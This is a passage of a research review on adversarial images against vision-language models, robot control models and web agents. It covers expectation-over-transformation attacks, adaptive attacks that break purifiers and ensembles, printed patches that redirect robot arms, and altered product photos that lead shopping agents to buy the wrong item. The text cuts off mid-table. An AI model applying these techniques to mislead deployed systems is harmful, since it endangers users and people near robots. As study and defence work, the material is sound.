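The four views disagree most clearly about what happens when a model looks at the image again. A model that crops, enlarges, filters or measures the image starts again from the pixels, so it isn't limited to the information in its first encoding. In an attacked photograph of a panda, for example, the pixels still show a panda. Someone who thinks reasoning can't correct a misread image could still accept that a second look might, provided the second reading doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

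### What five readings are worth

Suppose a model reads a picture five times, perhaps from five different crops, and accepts the answer that most readings give. Each reading is wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

If the errors are fully shared, all five readings are right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single reading. Using fifteen readings would cut the majority's error rate to 0.4% if the errors were independent, but would leave it at 20% if they were fully shared.

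Voting can also increase the error rate. If each reading is independently wrong 60% of the time, the majority vote of five readings is wrong 68% of the time. This assumes that the wrong readings all give the same answer, as they tend to when an attacker has chosen it. If the wrong answers differ, the right answer can win with two votes out of five.

### An attack that covers many views

An attacker who expects several readings can optimise against all of them at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a way to do this called expectation over transformation. The attacker picks a range T of transformations t, such as rotations, rescalings and changes of lighting, and looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

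E[log P(y_target | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))],

where both averages run over transformations drawn from T. The first term rewards a picture that gets the target label in many views. The second keeps the visible difference d from the original x small, and λ sets the balance between the two. At each step, the attacker draws some transformations at random, computes a gradient through each and averages them.

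The team altered 1,000 photographs this way and made 1,000 views of each by randomly combining rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, an ordinary classifier gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of these views and the correct label in 0.9%.

They then 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from a wide range of viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 of the photographs "rifle", gave 16 some other wrong label and recognised a turtle in two. It reliably recognised an unaltered turtle. A baseball altered to be classified as an espresso was less effective, and the classifier labelled it "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs.

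Voting across the hundred photographs of the turtle would not have corrected the classification. Even if the errors had been independent, a majority vote over five photographs would have produced "rifle" about 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a single photograph.

However, Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarial image generally needs a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of transformations. A model that looks again in varied ways might therefore force an attacker to make changes that people notice.

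### Filters the attacker did not plan for

Jia and colleagues filtered adversarial images from their own attack and two earlier ones before showing them to six commercial models. They used 100 pairs of images per model for each attack. The table gives the average success rate.

| Filter | Jia and colleagues' attack | MPCAttack | M-Attack-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% | 63.8% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% | 64.0% | 55.7% |
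| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% | 60.5% | 50.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7% | 56.7% | 49.5% |
| ComDefend, a learned purifier | 61.8% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| Median filter | 60.5% | 38.2% | 34.3% |
| DISCO, a learned purifier | 58.7% | 38.2% | 29.7% |

The median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of a three-by-three block, did about as well as the learned purifiers. Under the strongest attack, the models still misread most of the images with every filter.

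The filters were fixed, and Jia and colleagues describe no attempt to adapt their attack to them, so an attacker who prepared for them would probably do better. Their attack already used a mild form of the turtle method, varying each picture's brightness and colour balance during optimisation. Without this variation, its success rate on unfiltered pictures fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. This variation may explain why the median filter removed 29% of their attack's success but 45% of MPCAttack's. On GPT-5.4, a slight blur nearly stopped Yuan and colleagues' attack. How much a second look helps therefore depends heavily on which attack produced the picture.

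### Attackers who know the defence

In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defence, a network receives copies of one image at several resolutions with random noise added, and a separate classifier makes a prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that an answer needs support from more than one layer. The design relies on their finding that an attack on one layer often harms distant layers much less.

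The defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the standard test, at a budget of 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, suspected that CrossMax and the random noise were hiding useful gradients. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack, then tested the complete defence on the resulting images.

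| Attack on CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD computed without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

Combining this with a second attack lowered accuracy to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 13.6%, compared with 47.9% under AutoAttack. These are corrected figures, because a bug in the first version of the evaluation let the perturbations exceed the limit. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 pictures on networks without adversarial training, so the results don't cover versions of the defence that include it. In the version they tested, the layers' apparent independence mostly disappeared when an attacker optimised against all of them together.

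Diffusion purifiers have held up better. A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by removing noise. The purifier first adds enough random noise to a picture to mask much of the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. Each run uses fresh noise, so a system can purify a picture several times and combine the answers.

Early tests overrated these purifiers too. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts that DiffPure, the first well-known one, was originally reported to have 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but later researchers using full gradients estimated about 46.84%. The usual shortcut of ignoring the filter when computing the gradient works poorly against diffusion purifiers, which *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes to how much they change even a clean picture.

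Attacking through the whole purifier takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that followed uninformative gradients did no more harm than random noise. A second attack cut the estimated worst-case accuracy on 64 correctly classified pictures to 14.1%, but it took two days on two data-centre GPUs. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because the purifier's randomness sometimes causes errors by itself.

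The best recent test uses a shopping agent. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-VL-8B a web page with five products and asked it to choose a particular one. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255. The change was easy to see, but people could still recognise the products. One version of the attacker knew only the agent's model, while the other also knew the defence and optimised the image through it for 60 steps on each page.

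| Defence | Points lost on clean pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware of defence | Accuracy, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same purifier, stronger noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression and random noise worked mainly because the attacker didn't know about them. The stronger purifier kept most of its benefit even when the attacker knew about it, which is the best evidence so far that looking at the image again can withstand an attacker who has prepared for it. The test included only 60 attacked pages, so the purifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71% to 90%.

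It could also be lower under a better attack. Lin and colleagues describe the purifiers' results as upper bounds. Their attacker averaged over only two noise draws per step, while Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 to break the multi-resolution ensemble.

The purifier seems to work without restoring the original picture. In one measurement by Lin and colleagues, about 91% of the energy of smooth perturbations remained in the product photograph after purification. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly finds that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect a perturbation. That may be enough to stop an attack, but a better attack could use what remains of the perturbation.

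Purification can also destroy details the model needs. When Lin and colleagues shrank photographs to 256 by 256 pixels before purifying them, as some purifiers do, accuracy on questions about text in the pictures fell by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced accuracy by only 4.0 points.

### Whether models use the crops they request

Some reasoning models can look at an image again without a separate purifier. In "thinking with images", the model writes a request that names a tool, gives the coordinates of a region and often describes what to look for there. Software crops and enlarges the region, the encoder turns it into new vectors, and the model continues reasoning. Developers usually train this behavior with example sessions, reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, or both.

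Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, attribute the benefit of zooming in mainly to reduced interference, because cropping removes surrounding content that makes a tiny label harder to read. A crop of an attacked picture still contains attacked pixels, though. Enlarging them changes how they line up with the encoder's patches, which could weaken the attack. But M-Attack already uses random crops when it optimises a picture, so its attacks are designed to work on crops too.

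The model also chooses where to look based on its first reading. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Thinking with Images*, show on ordinary pictures how a badly chosen crop leads to a wrong answer. Their method samples several chains of thought, each with its own crops, discards those in which the model was uncertain, and takes a weighted vote among the remaining answers. If an adversarial image makes the model confidently wrong, the wrong answer could pass this filter and win the vote.

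New crops can help only if the model uses them. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 example sessions. One version received the crops it requested. The other received a short text stating that the image had been skipped, in both training and testing. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large photographs, the version with crops scored 78.5% and the version without them scored 78.0%. Over six tests, the version without crops scored 1.4 points higher on average.

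Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a tool call is the written request, which states where to look and for what. Their results also fit a narrower explanation, that crops seemed useless because neither trained version of the model had learned to use tools well. The original model, answering directly without tools, scored 80.6% on V\* and beat both trained versions on the six-test average.

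An audit of six models suggests that this matters. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced every crop a model requested with a random crop from elsewhere in the same picture. The results on V\* for four of the models follow.

| Model | No tools | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
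| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes and Thyme barely reacted to the wrong crops. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL often detected that a crop didn't match their request and called the tool again, and many attempts therefore reached the limit on tool calls. Some of their drop in accuracy comes from these attempts ending without an answer. But when Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy was still well below normal, so these two models probably rely on what the crops show.

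A model can pay attention to a crop and still misread it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced a model's first crop with one that either contained the object in question or didn't. DeepEyes reported the object as present in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it. CodeV, which was trained to zoom in on the right region, reported it as absent in 87.9% of the crops that contained it.

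*CodeV* (2025) reported that the model's reasoning changed a great deal when researchers tampered with its tool outputs, and concluded that the model relies on them. Both findings can be true, since a model can react to a crop and still misdescribe it.

Zhao and colleagues think the habit comes from training on questions that a model can answer without zooming. As they retrained DeepEyes, its accuracy without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it falsely reported seeing the object rose from 51.7% to 100%. They then trained a model mainly on questions where the right crop improved its answers, and it judged 94.5% of the substituted crops correctly. So developers can train a model to use a second look well, though many existing models don't. A model like DeepEyes, which confirms whatever it expected to find, would gain almost nothing from new crops of an adversarial image.

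### The test that is missing

Apparently no one has published a test of models that call crop and zoom tools against images optimised to still fool them after cropping and zooming. Xu and colleagues attacked cropping models with the closest design, but those models drew only a single box, and the attacks didn't target the crop.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* covers three models that imitate visual operations in their hidden states. White-box attacks at 4/255 cut their accuracy on V\* from 70–73% to 0.3–6.3%. The hidden visual steps changed little under attack, and replacing them with zeros hardly affected accuracy, so the models barely relied on them even without an attack. Because these models never return to the pixels, their failure is weak evidence about models that do.

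A direct test could start with pictures that a tool-using model reads correctly when they are clean. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good choice, because its weights are public and it relies on its crops. The researchers would make two attacked versions of each picture at the same budget, one optimised only for the whole picture and one optimised over many crops, sizes and filters. The model would then answer under five conditions:

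- directly, without reasoning
- after reasoning in text only, with as many tokens as it uses when it calls tools
- with crops from the attacked picture
- with a text placeholder in place of each crop
- with crops from the clean picture, to show the most that a second look could achieve

The main result would be how often the model first misreads an attacked picture and then corrects itself. If it does so more often with real crops than with the placeholder, the new pixels are helping. If that advantage disappears when the attacker has optimised over crops, the readings of the crop and the whole picture share their errors. The researchers should also report how often the model misreads a crop when it has misread the whole picture, because average accuracy can't show whether the errors are independent.

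### A second opinion from another encoder

A system could also show the same picture to a second model with a different encoder. This works well if the attacker knows only the first encoder. For instance, adversarial images computed on the ordinary encoder did not work on Schlarmann and colleagues' robust encoder.

It works less well against attacks built to transfer. Jia and colleagues used five open networks to compute images that fooled 17 other models, including GPT-5.5 (69.6% of the time), Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (82.2%). If these three models failed independently, at least two would report the attacker's target on 86% of the images, so a majority vote would be fooled more often than any of the three alone.

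Checking whether the models disagree would be more useful than taking their vote. If the models failed independently, at least one of the three would resist the attack on 56% of the images. That figure would drop to 30% if their errors overlapped as much as these rates allow. Jia and colleagues don't report how often the same image fooled several models, so the true figure is unknown.

Xu and colleagues found that using Grounding DINO, a separate object detector, made their cropping models more robust. An attacker who knows about the detector could optimise the image against it too, but would then have to fool two networks trained for different tasks.

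Asking the same model again in different words gives evidence that is less independent. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) rephrase a question, split it into smaller ones and combine the answers, and they report consistent gains against several attacks. An attack on the encoder alone doesn't depend on the question's wording, so there is little reason to expect this method to stop it.

### Detecting an attacked image

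A system that can't recover an image's true content may still detect that something is wrong. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses the fragility of adversarial images as a sign of tampering. It makes ten altered copies of a picture, using large crops, hidden pixels, blur and JPEG compression, and compares the encoder's vectors for the copies with those for the original. Clean pictures usually give similar vectors. If the average similarity is too low, the model describes every copy, and a further check compares the descriptions. If these also diverge, a language model combines them, keeping what most of them share and dropping details that appear only once or twice.

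The combining step works if the false content varies from copy to copy while the true content stays the same. Expectation over transformation is designed to produce a picture whose copies all show the same false content. Such a picture could pass the similarity check and also win the comparison of descriptions. Kadvil and colleagues tested their system against three existing attacks in their standard form, so their results don't show how it would do against an attack optimised over the system's ten transformations.

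SSNI, one of Lin and colleagues' purifiers, estimates how disturbed each part of a picture looks and adds noise accordingly. Smooth, slowly varying perturbations raised this estimate by only about 1% on the attacked product photograph, although people could see the changes. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, SSNI was less accurate (56.7%) than a fixed amount of noise that did equal harm to performance on clean pages (75.0%).

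False alarms limit how a system can respond to a flagged picture. Kadvil and colleagues set the first check to flag 5% of clean pictures. At that rate, if attackers have altered one picture in 1,000, even a check that catches every attack raises about 50 false alarms for each real one. That is acceptable when an alarm only triggers more computation, as in their system, but would be a serious problem for a system that rejected every flagged picture or sent it to a person.

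## Robots and vehicles that act on what they see

Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and a written instruction. If one of these models misreads an image, the robot may act on the mistake, for example by picking up a knife, whereas a person can still ignore a chatbot's wrong description. The models also have little time to choose each movement, and each movement changes what the cameras show next.

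### From camera frames to movements

At each step, the model receives one or more camera frames and an instruction such as "put the bottle into the pot". Many models also receive the current positions of the robot's joints. A vision encoder processes the frames, as in other multimodal models, but the last stage outputs movements. For a robot arm, each movement is usually seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. Some models choose each number from a fixed list of values, as if it were a word, and others compute it directly.

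*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, by Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, writes the whole process as

aₜ = f_a(f_r(f_v(oₜ), ℓ)).

Here oₜ is the camera image at time t, ℓ is the instruction and aₜ is the movement. The vision encoder is f_v, the reasoning stage is f_r and the stage that produces movements is f_a. In some models, f_r writes a plan, which can be a sentence, a box around the object to grasp or a path for the hand. In others, f_r passes the internal vectors through the same layers several times without writing anything. Many models have no reasoning stage.

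Each movement a robot makes changes what its camera sees next. Suppose an arm makes 20 small movements per second and an attack shifts each one 0.5 cm too far to the left. After two seconds, the arm has made 40 movements and its hand is 20 cm off target. Even if the attack stops then, the model has to continue from a position it would not normally have reached.

### Three robot models under attack

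Trinh and colleagues tested whether reasoning before acting helps a robot cope with a disturbed input. They compared three open models. OpenVLA-OFT has no reasoning stage, DeepThinkVLA writes a plan, and RD-VLA runs a hidden loop 12 times. Each model controlled a simulated robot arm on 40 tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of household tasks such as putting a bottle of tomato sauce in a basket. Each model attempted every task 15 times under each condition.

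The researchers disturbed one stage at a time. At the vision stage, they added random noise to the camera images or ran white-box attacks with one step (FGSM) or ten steps (PGD). At the action stage, they added noise to the movement commands. The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks.

| Disturbance | No reasoning | Written plan | Hidden loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
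| Heavy camera noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| Single-step attack, 8/255 | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (transfer attack) |
| Ten-step attack, 4/255 | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| Ten-step attack, 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Moderate noise on movements | 80.5% | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| Heavy noise on movements | 0.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% |

Under the ten-step attack at 8/255, the model with a written plan completed about half its tasks, the model without reasoning completed fewer than a fifth, and the model with a hidden loop completed none. The hidden-loop model also did far worse than the other two under camera noise. The difference between those two was small enough to be chance. Heavy noise on the movements made all three models fail almost all their tasks, which is unsurprising because that noise enters after any reasoning has finished.

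### Whether the written plan made the difference

The ranking under the ten-step attack is consistent with written plans helping, but the three models differ in much more than how they reason. OpenVLA-OFT has about seven billion parameters, DeepThinkVLA about three billion and RD-VLA half a billion. DeepThinkVLA also uses a different underlying vision-language model from the other two. It chooses each movement from 2,048 fixed values, while the others compute theirs directly. With only one model of each kind, any of these differences could explain the result.

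The single-step attack reverses the order of the first two models, leaving OpenVLA-OFT with 83.5% task success and DeepThinkVLA with 55.8%. The ten-step attack is the better test because it is stronger, but it may not have been equally strong against both models. Going from one step to ten at 8/255 cut task success by 65 points for OpenVLA-OFT but only six for DeepThinkVLA. At 4/255, the extra steps made almost no difference for DeepThinkVLA (75.0% and 75.5%).

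One possible reason is how the researchers computed the attack. For the single-step version, they held DeepThinkVLA's original plan fixed while computing the gradient, then let the model write a new plan from the altered image. If they did the same at each of the ten steps, they optimised the attack against text that the model would replace, as the 2024 attacks on chains of thought did. An attack that accounted for changes in the plan might lower the 49.8%.

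A more direct test is to switch the plan off in the same model. Under heavy camera noise, DeepThinkVLA completed 92.7% of its tasks with its normal plan and 91.2% when Trinh and colleagues gave it an empty one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and their analysis indicates that any real effect is smaller than five percentage points. This test is also limited, because the model had not learned to work from an empty plan. The researchers ran it only on clean and noisy images, so nobody knows whether switching the plan off would change the result under an adversarial attack.

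DeepThinkVLA doesn't seem to depend much on its plan. When the researchers replaced the object named in the plan with a random one, the robot still completed 87.0% of its tasks. When they shuffled the plan, it completed 95.5%. So even a plan that names the right object probably can't do much to correct a misread image.

Other robot models follow their plans closely. GraspVLA, for example, plans by drawing a box around an object. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave it the instruction for one task and the plan for another. It completed the task in the plan 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. A correct plan could help such a model, but an attacker who can change the plan can control what the arm does.

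Huang and colleagues then attacked GraspVLA and two other planning models in simulation, trying to make each robot carry out a task the attacker chose. Attacks aimed only at the movements succeeded in 0% to 10% of attempts, depending on the model, while attacks aimed at both the plan and the movements succeeded in 34% to 76%. The plan is therefore a useful target for an attacker, but because the experiment compared two attacks on the same models, it doesn't show whether the robots would be safer without a plan.

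People can also check a written plan, but Trinh and colleagues found that automatic checks comparing the plan with the action were unreliable against an attacker who knew about them.

### Whether the hidden loop multiplies errors

RD-VLA may perform poorly because each pass through its loop enlarges a disturbance slightly, which could make it very large after 12 passes. Under camera noise, RD-VLA's movements changed 8.2 times as much as OpenVLA-OFT's. If the loop caused all of this difference, each pass would enlarge the disturbance by about 19%, since 1.192¹² ≈ 8.2. Going from 8 passes to 12 would then roughly double the disturbance, since 1.192⁴ ≈ 2.

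Trinh and colleagues ran RD-VLA with 4, 8 and 12 passes under the ten-step attack. They divided the average change in the robot's movements by the size of the change to the image. This ratio was 48.7 with 4 and 8 passes and 49.0 with 12, so the extra passes did not amplify the error. They conclude that the weakness lies in the encoder and in the state the loop settles into, rather than in errors that grow from pass to pass.

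The attack may have been too strong for this test to rule out that its effect grows with extra passes. Halving the budget to 4/255 reduced the average change in the movements by less than 2%, which suggests that the attack had already pushed the movements about as far as they would go and that extra passes could hardly have pushed them further. A weaker attack would leave room for any growth to show. Still, RD-VLA failed every task at all three depths, so shortening the loop is not a practical defence.

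RD-VLA may be a fragile model in general. Without any attack, its success rate fell from 92.5% to 12.1% when the researchers changed the background textures, and to 25.4% when they reworded the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's success rates under the same changes were 77.5% and 85.0%. A disturbed image can't explain the trouble with reworded instructions, so it is too early to blame hidden reasoning in general for RD-VLA's results under attack.

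### Printed patches on real robot arms

All of those tests changed the image after the camera took it. An attacker without access to the camera's data has to change the scene, usually with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed where the camera can see it. A patch covers only part of the picture but can use any colours, so the usual limit on changes to each pixel doesn't apply.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report one of the larger tests on a real robot. They printed a patch 18 cm square and mounted it in the workspace of an industrial arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B. With the patch in place, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. Each percentage comes from 50 trials, so chance can't explain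 drops this large.

The attackers in this study designed the patch after seeing only the start of the robot's movement, and computing a patch took less than a minute. But they needed information from inside the model, including which parts of the image it attended to.

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. Huang and colleagues told a real robot arm running GraspVLA to pick up a carrot and tried to make it pick up a knife instead. With a patch flat on the table, the model's plan switched to the knife at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only 5. They also printed patches as tablecloths and placed objects on top. The more effective tablecloth worked in 19 of 50 trials, and one that looked more like an ordinary picture worked in 17.

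In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make patches that look like normal objects in the scene. They describe the printed version as an on-demand switch for the behaviour of a real Franka robot arm. In simulation, their method also worked without access to the model's internals, as long as the attacker could submit images and see the resulting movements.

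Some of the harm in such tests may come from putting any unfamiliar object in front of the camera. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, compared their adversarial patch with a random one in simulation. On the model they had used to compute the adversarial patch, the success rate was 95.5% with no patch, 62.3% with the random patch and 32.5% with the adversarial one, so the random patch caused about half as large a drop as the adversarial patch. On a second model, LaWAM, the random patch lowered the success rate only from 99% to 92.3%, while one version of the adversarial patch lowered it to 41.8%. Wang, Han and colleagues report no random patch in their trials on the real arm, so part of the drop they measured could come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

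The conditions also favoured the attackers. Wang, Han and colleagues kept their patch roughly facing a fixed overhead camera, so its distance and angle hardly varied. Huang and colleagues measured the angle of the table and corrected for colour changes from their printer and camera. An attacker who could not prepare this way would probably do worse, particularly in changing light.

### Altered road signs

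Researchers began attacking the systems that read road signs in cars before they began attacking robot arms. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks that use printed patches, stickers on the camera, projected light, lasers and shadows. Light and shadows help the attacker because they leave nothing on the sign.

A patch on a traffic sign has to keep working as a car approaches and the sign's size and angle in the image change. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches along the edges of signs by photographing printed copies from several distances and angles. The attack kept some of its effect, including on recognition networks other than the one used to compute the patches. But the copies were printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, so the distances don't translate directly to a road. The test also covered only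 the network that classifies the sign, which is one part of a car's system.

The rest of the system can change whether an attack works. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) measured attacks on commercial systems and found that these systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign.

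Suppose a system has 20 chances to detect a sign, and an attack makes each one fail 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, all 20 chances fail about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the chances all succeed or fail together, that figure is 90%. Successive frames of the same patch are probably somewhere in between.

The same memory could help an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection may be enough. An attack with a 5% chance of success on each independent try has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Repeated frames therefore protect against some attacks and make others easier, depending on how the system combines the frames.

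Researchers staged all of these failures, on robot arms and road signs, as experiments. None is a recorded attack on a robot or car in everyday use. The success rates show how well an attack can work once it is in place, but not how often people attempt one.

### Correction through movement and other sensors

There is some evidence that a moving robot can correct mistakes because it constantly receives new images. In the carrot and knife trials, the attack often changed the plan at some point without keeping control long enough to finish the attacker's task. Wang, Han and colleagues found that short, tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt, which they attribute to the robot correcting small errors before the task ended. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) adds that a real robot smooths its movements, which can partly offset wrong commands, though the robot still failed in all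 three reported trials with patches in different places.

An attack can also do damage that new images don't undo. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this on simulated arms controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, which plans eight movements at a time and looks at a new image every 0.4 seconds. They removed an adversarial patch partway through a task and let the model continue with clean images. For comparison, they also tested a random patch of the same size, and added errors as large as those caused by the attack but in one randomly chosen direction. The table shows how often the robot then completed its task, on a set of long tasks that it always completed when undisturbed.

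| Time after the patch began to affect movements | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Equally large errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 94.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 95.7% | 87.0% |

After two seconds, the robot recovered from the adversarial patch in just over a third of cases. It recovered far more often from equally large errors in a random direction, so the attack must push the robot into positions that are especially hard to continue from. No object left the workspace, and every failed attempt ended because the robot ran out of time, so some of them might have succeeded with more time.

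These results bear on how long a robot can safely reason before acting. Wu, Guo and colleagues also trained an add-on that helps the model act correctly while the patch is still visible. The robot completed 47.4% of the long tasks when they activated the add-on after 0.4 seconds, 20.5% when they waited two seconds, and 7.7% without it. Each run had only 26 episodes, but the drop from waiting was much larger than the differences between the training methods they compared.

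InstructVLA, one of the planning models in *TRAP*, takes nearly 1.3 seconds to produce each decision. If a robot arm keeps moving while its model reasons, even a correct decision may come too late. The arm can often pause until the model finishes, but a car in traffic usually can't.

Adding cameras helps only if the attacker can't affect all of them. Many robot arms use one camera overlooking the workspace and another on the wrist. Liu, Lin and colleagues designed their patch to work in both views at once, accounting for perspective and for objects that partly cover it. Their results are from simulation, but they suggest that a second camera that sees the same patch can easily lead to the same error.

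Sensors that don't use light, such as those that measure a robot's joint angles, are more promising because a printed pattern can't change their readings. But giving the model these readings as an extra input isn't enough. OpenVLA-OFT already receives joint angles, and a patch that stayed in view still cut its success on the long tasks from 91% to 9%.

Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use the joint angles as a check on the camera instead. They calculate where the arm must appear in the image, given its joint angles, its shape and the position of the camera. They then look at the encoder's vectors to find which squares of the image look like the robot to the model, and measure the mismatch as

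D = √(Σₖ πₖ · dₖ²).

Here πₖ is the share of the evidence for "robot" that falls in square k, and dₖ is the distance from that square to the nearest part of the real arm. If the model sees the arm in the right place, D is close to zero. Many patches that work across different tasks either create something like a second robot in the encoder's output or hide the real one, and both raise D. When D is too high, the system finds the squares that contribute most to the mismatch and stops the encoder from using them.

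A real robot arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the check on, the check detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the arm completed the task in 16 of them. With only 20 trials, the true success rate with the check could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, but it is clearly better than with no defence.

The check also held up against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. Wang, Xu and Li designed patches to keep D low while still disrupting the robot, but the patches that avoided detection did little more harm than random noise. They tested only one kind of attack, on one model and one set of simulated tasks, so a better attack may exist. Evading the check is still difficult, because these attacks seem to work largely by confusing the model about where the robot is.

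Joint sensors can't distinguish a carrot from a knife, so a patch that changes only what an object looks like to the model could leave the arm where the check expects it. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that their method doesn't cover such attacks, and they did not test it against the *TRAP* patches. To catch a mistake about an object, a robot would need a measurement that distinguishes the intended object from the one it is about to grasp, such as weight or shape by touch, which it might get only after closing its gripper.

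## Software agents that read screens

A computer-use agent is a multimodal model that operates a computer for someone by looking at the screen and deciding where to click and what to type. An attacker can show an altered picture to a software agent much more easily than to a robot, since anyone who sells or posts something online can upload a picture.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which such agents work. Software takes a screenshot and makes a labelled list of the buttons, links and pictures on the page. The model receives the screenshot, the list and the user's request, and writes an action, often with some reasoning. The software extracts the action, such as a click on element 21, discards the rest of the text, and carries out the action. The loop then repeats with a new screenshot.

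Almost every web page has some content that strangers control. Anthropic, which makes a browser agent, lists web pages, embedded documents, adverts and scripts as possible routes for an attack. A seller on a shopping site chooses the photo of their own product, though they can't change the site's layout or anyone else's listing.

### From a misread photo to a purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest blue mug on a shopping site. The seller of a green mug has altered its photo so that the agent's vision encoder produces vectors typical of a blue one. The agent writes that the third listing is the cheapest blue mug, plans to buy it and clicks on it. The basket page shows only "Ceramic mug, 300 ml" and the price, so nothing there contradicts the first reading. The agent buys the green mug, even though each step after the misreading was reasonable given the one before.

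Han and colleagues measured how often agents carry a wrong choice like this through to the end. They altered one picture on a page by up to 16/255 and tested agents built on six open models on 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a test shop. The altered picture existed only in the researchers' browser. They used only tasks in which the agent chose a different item when the picture was unaltered.

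On average, the agents chose the attacker's item 91.9% of the time. One of them, SeeAct, chose it 90.0% of the time and completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of all tasks, which means it carried out about 97% of its wrong choices. Most of the remaining attempts failed because of page-loading errors, pop-ups or login screens, not because the agent reversed its choice.

These agents may have had little reason to change their choices, because the attacker's item was often a plausible match for the request. The models were also fairly small, and the attackers had full access to them. When Han and colleagues tried the same pictures on models from other families, the attack's success rate fell to between 4.5% and 23.8%.

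### What extra components do to an agent

Much of this research builds on *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which introduces 200 tasks for a test environment with classified ads, a shop and a forum. In some tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to believe something false about an item, such as its colour or price. In others, the attacker wanted it to do something the user hadn't asked for, such as adding the item to the basket.

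The attacker could change one picture by up to 16/256, and that picture took up less than 5% of the page. The researchers chose tasks that a good agent could complete when not under attack. They started each run on the page with the altered picture, so the results don't account for the chance that an agent never comes across it.

| Agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
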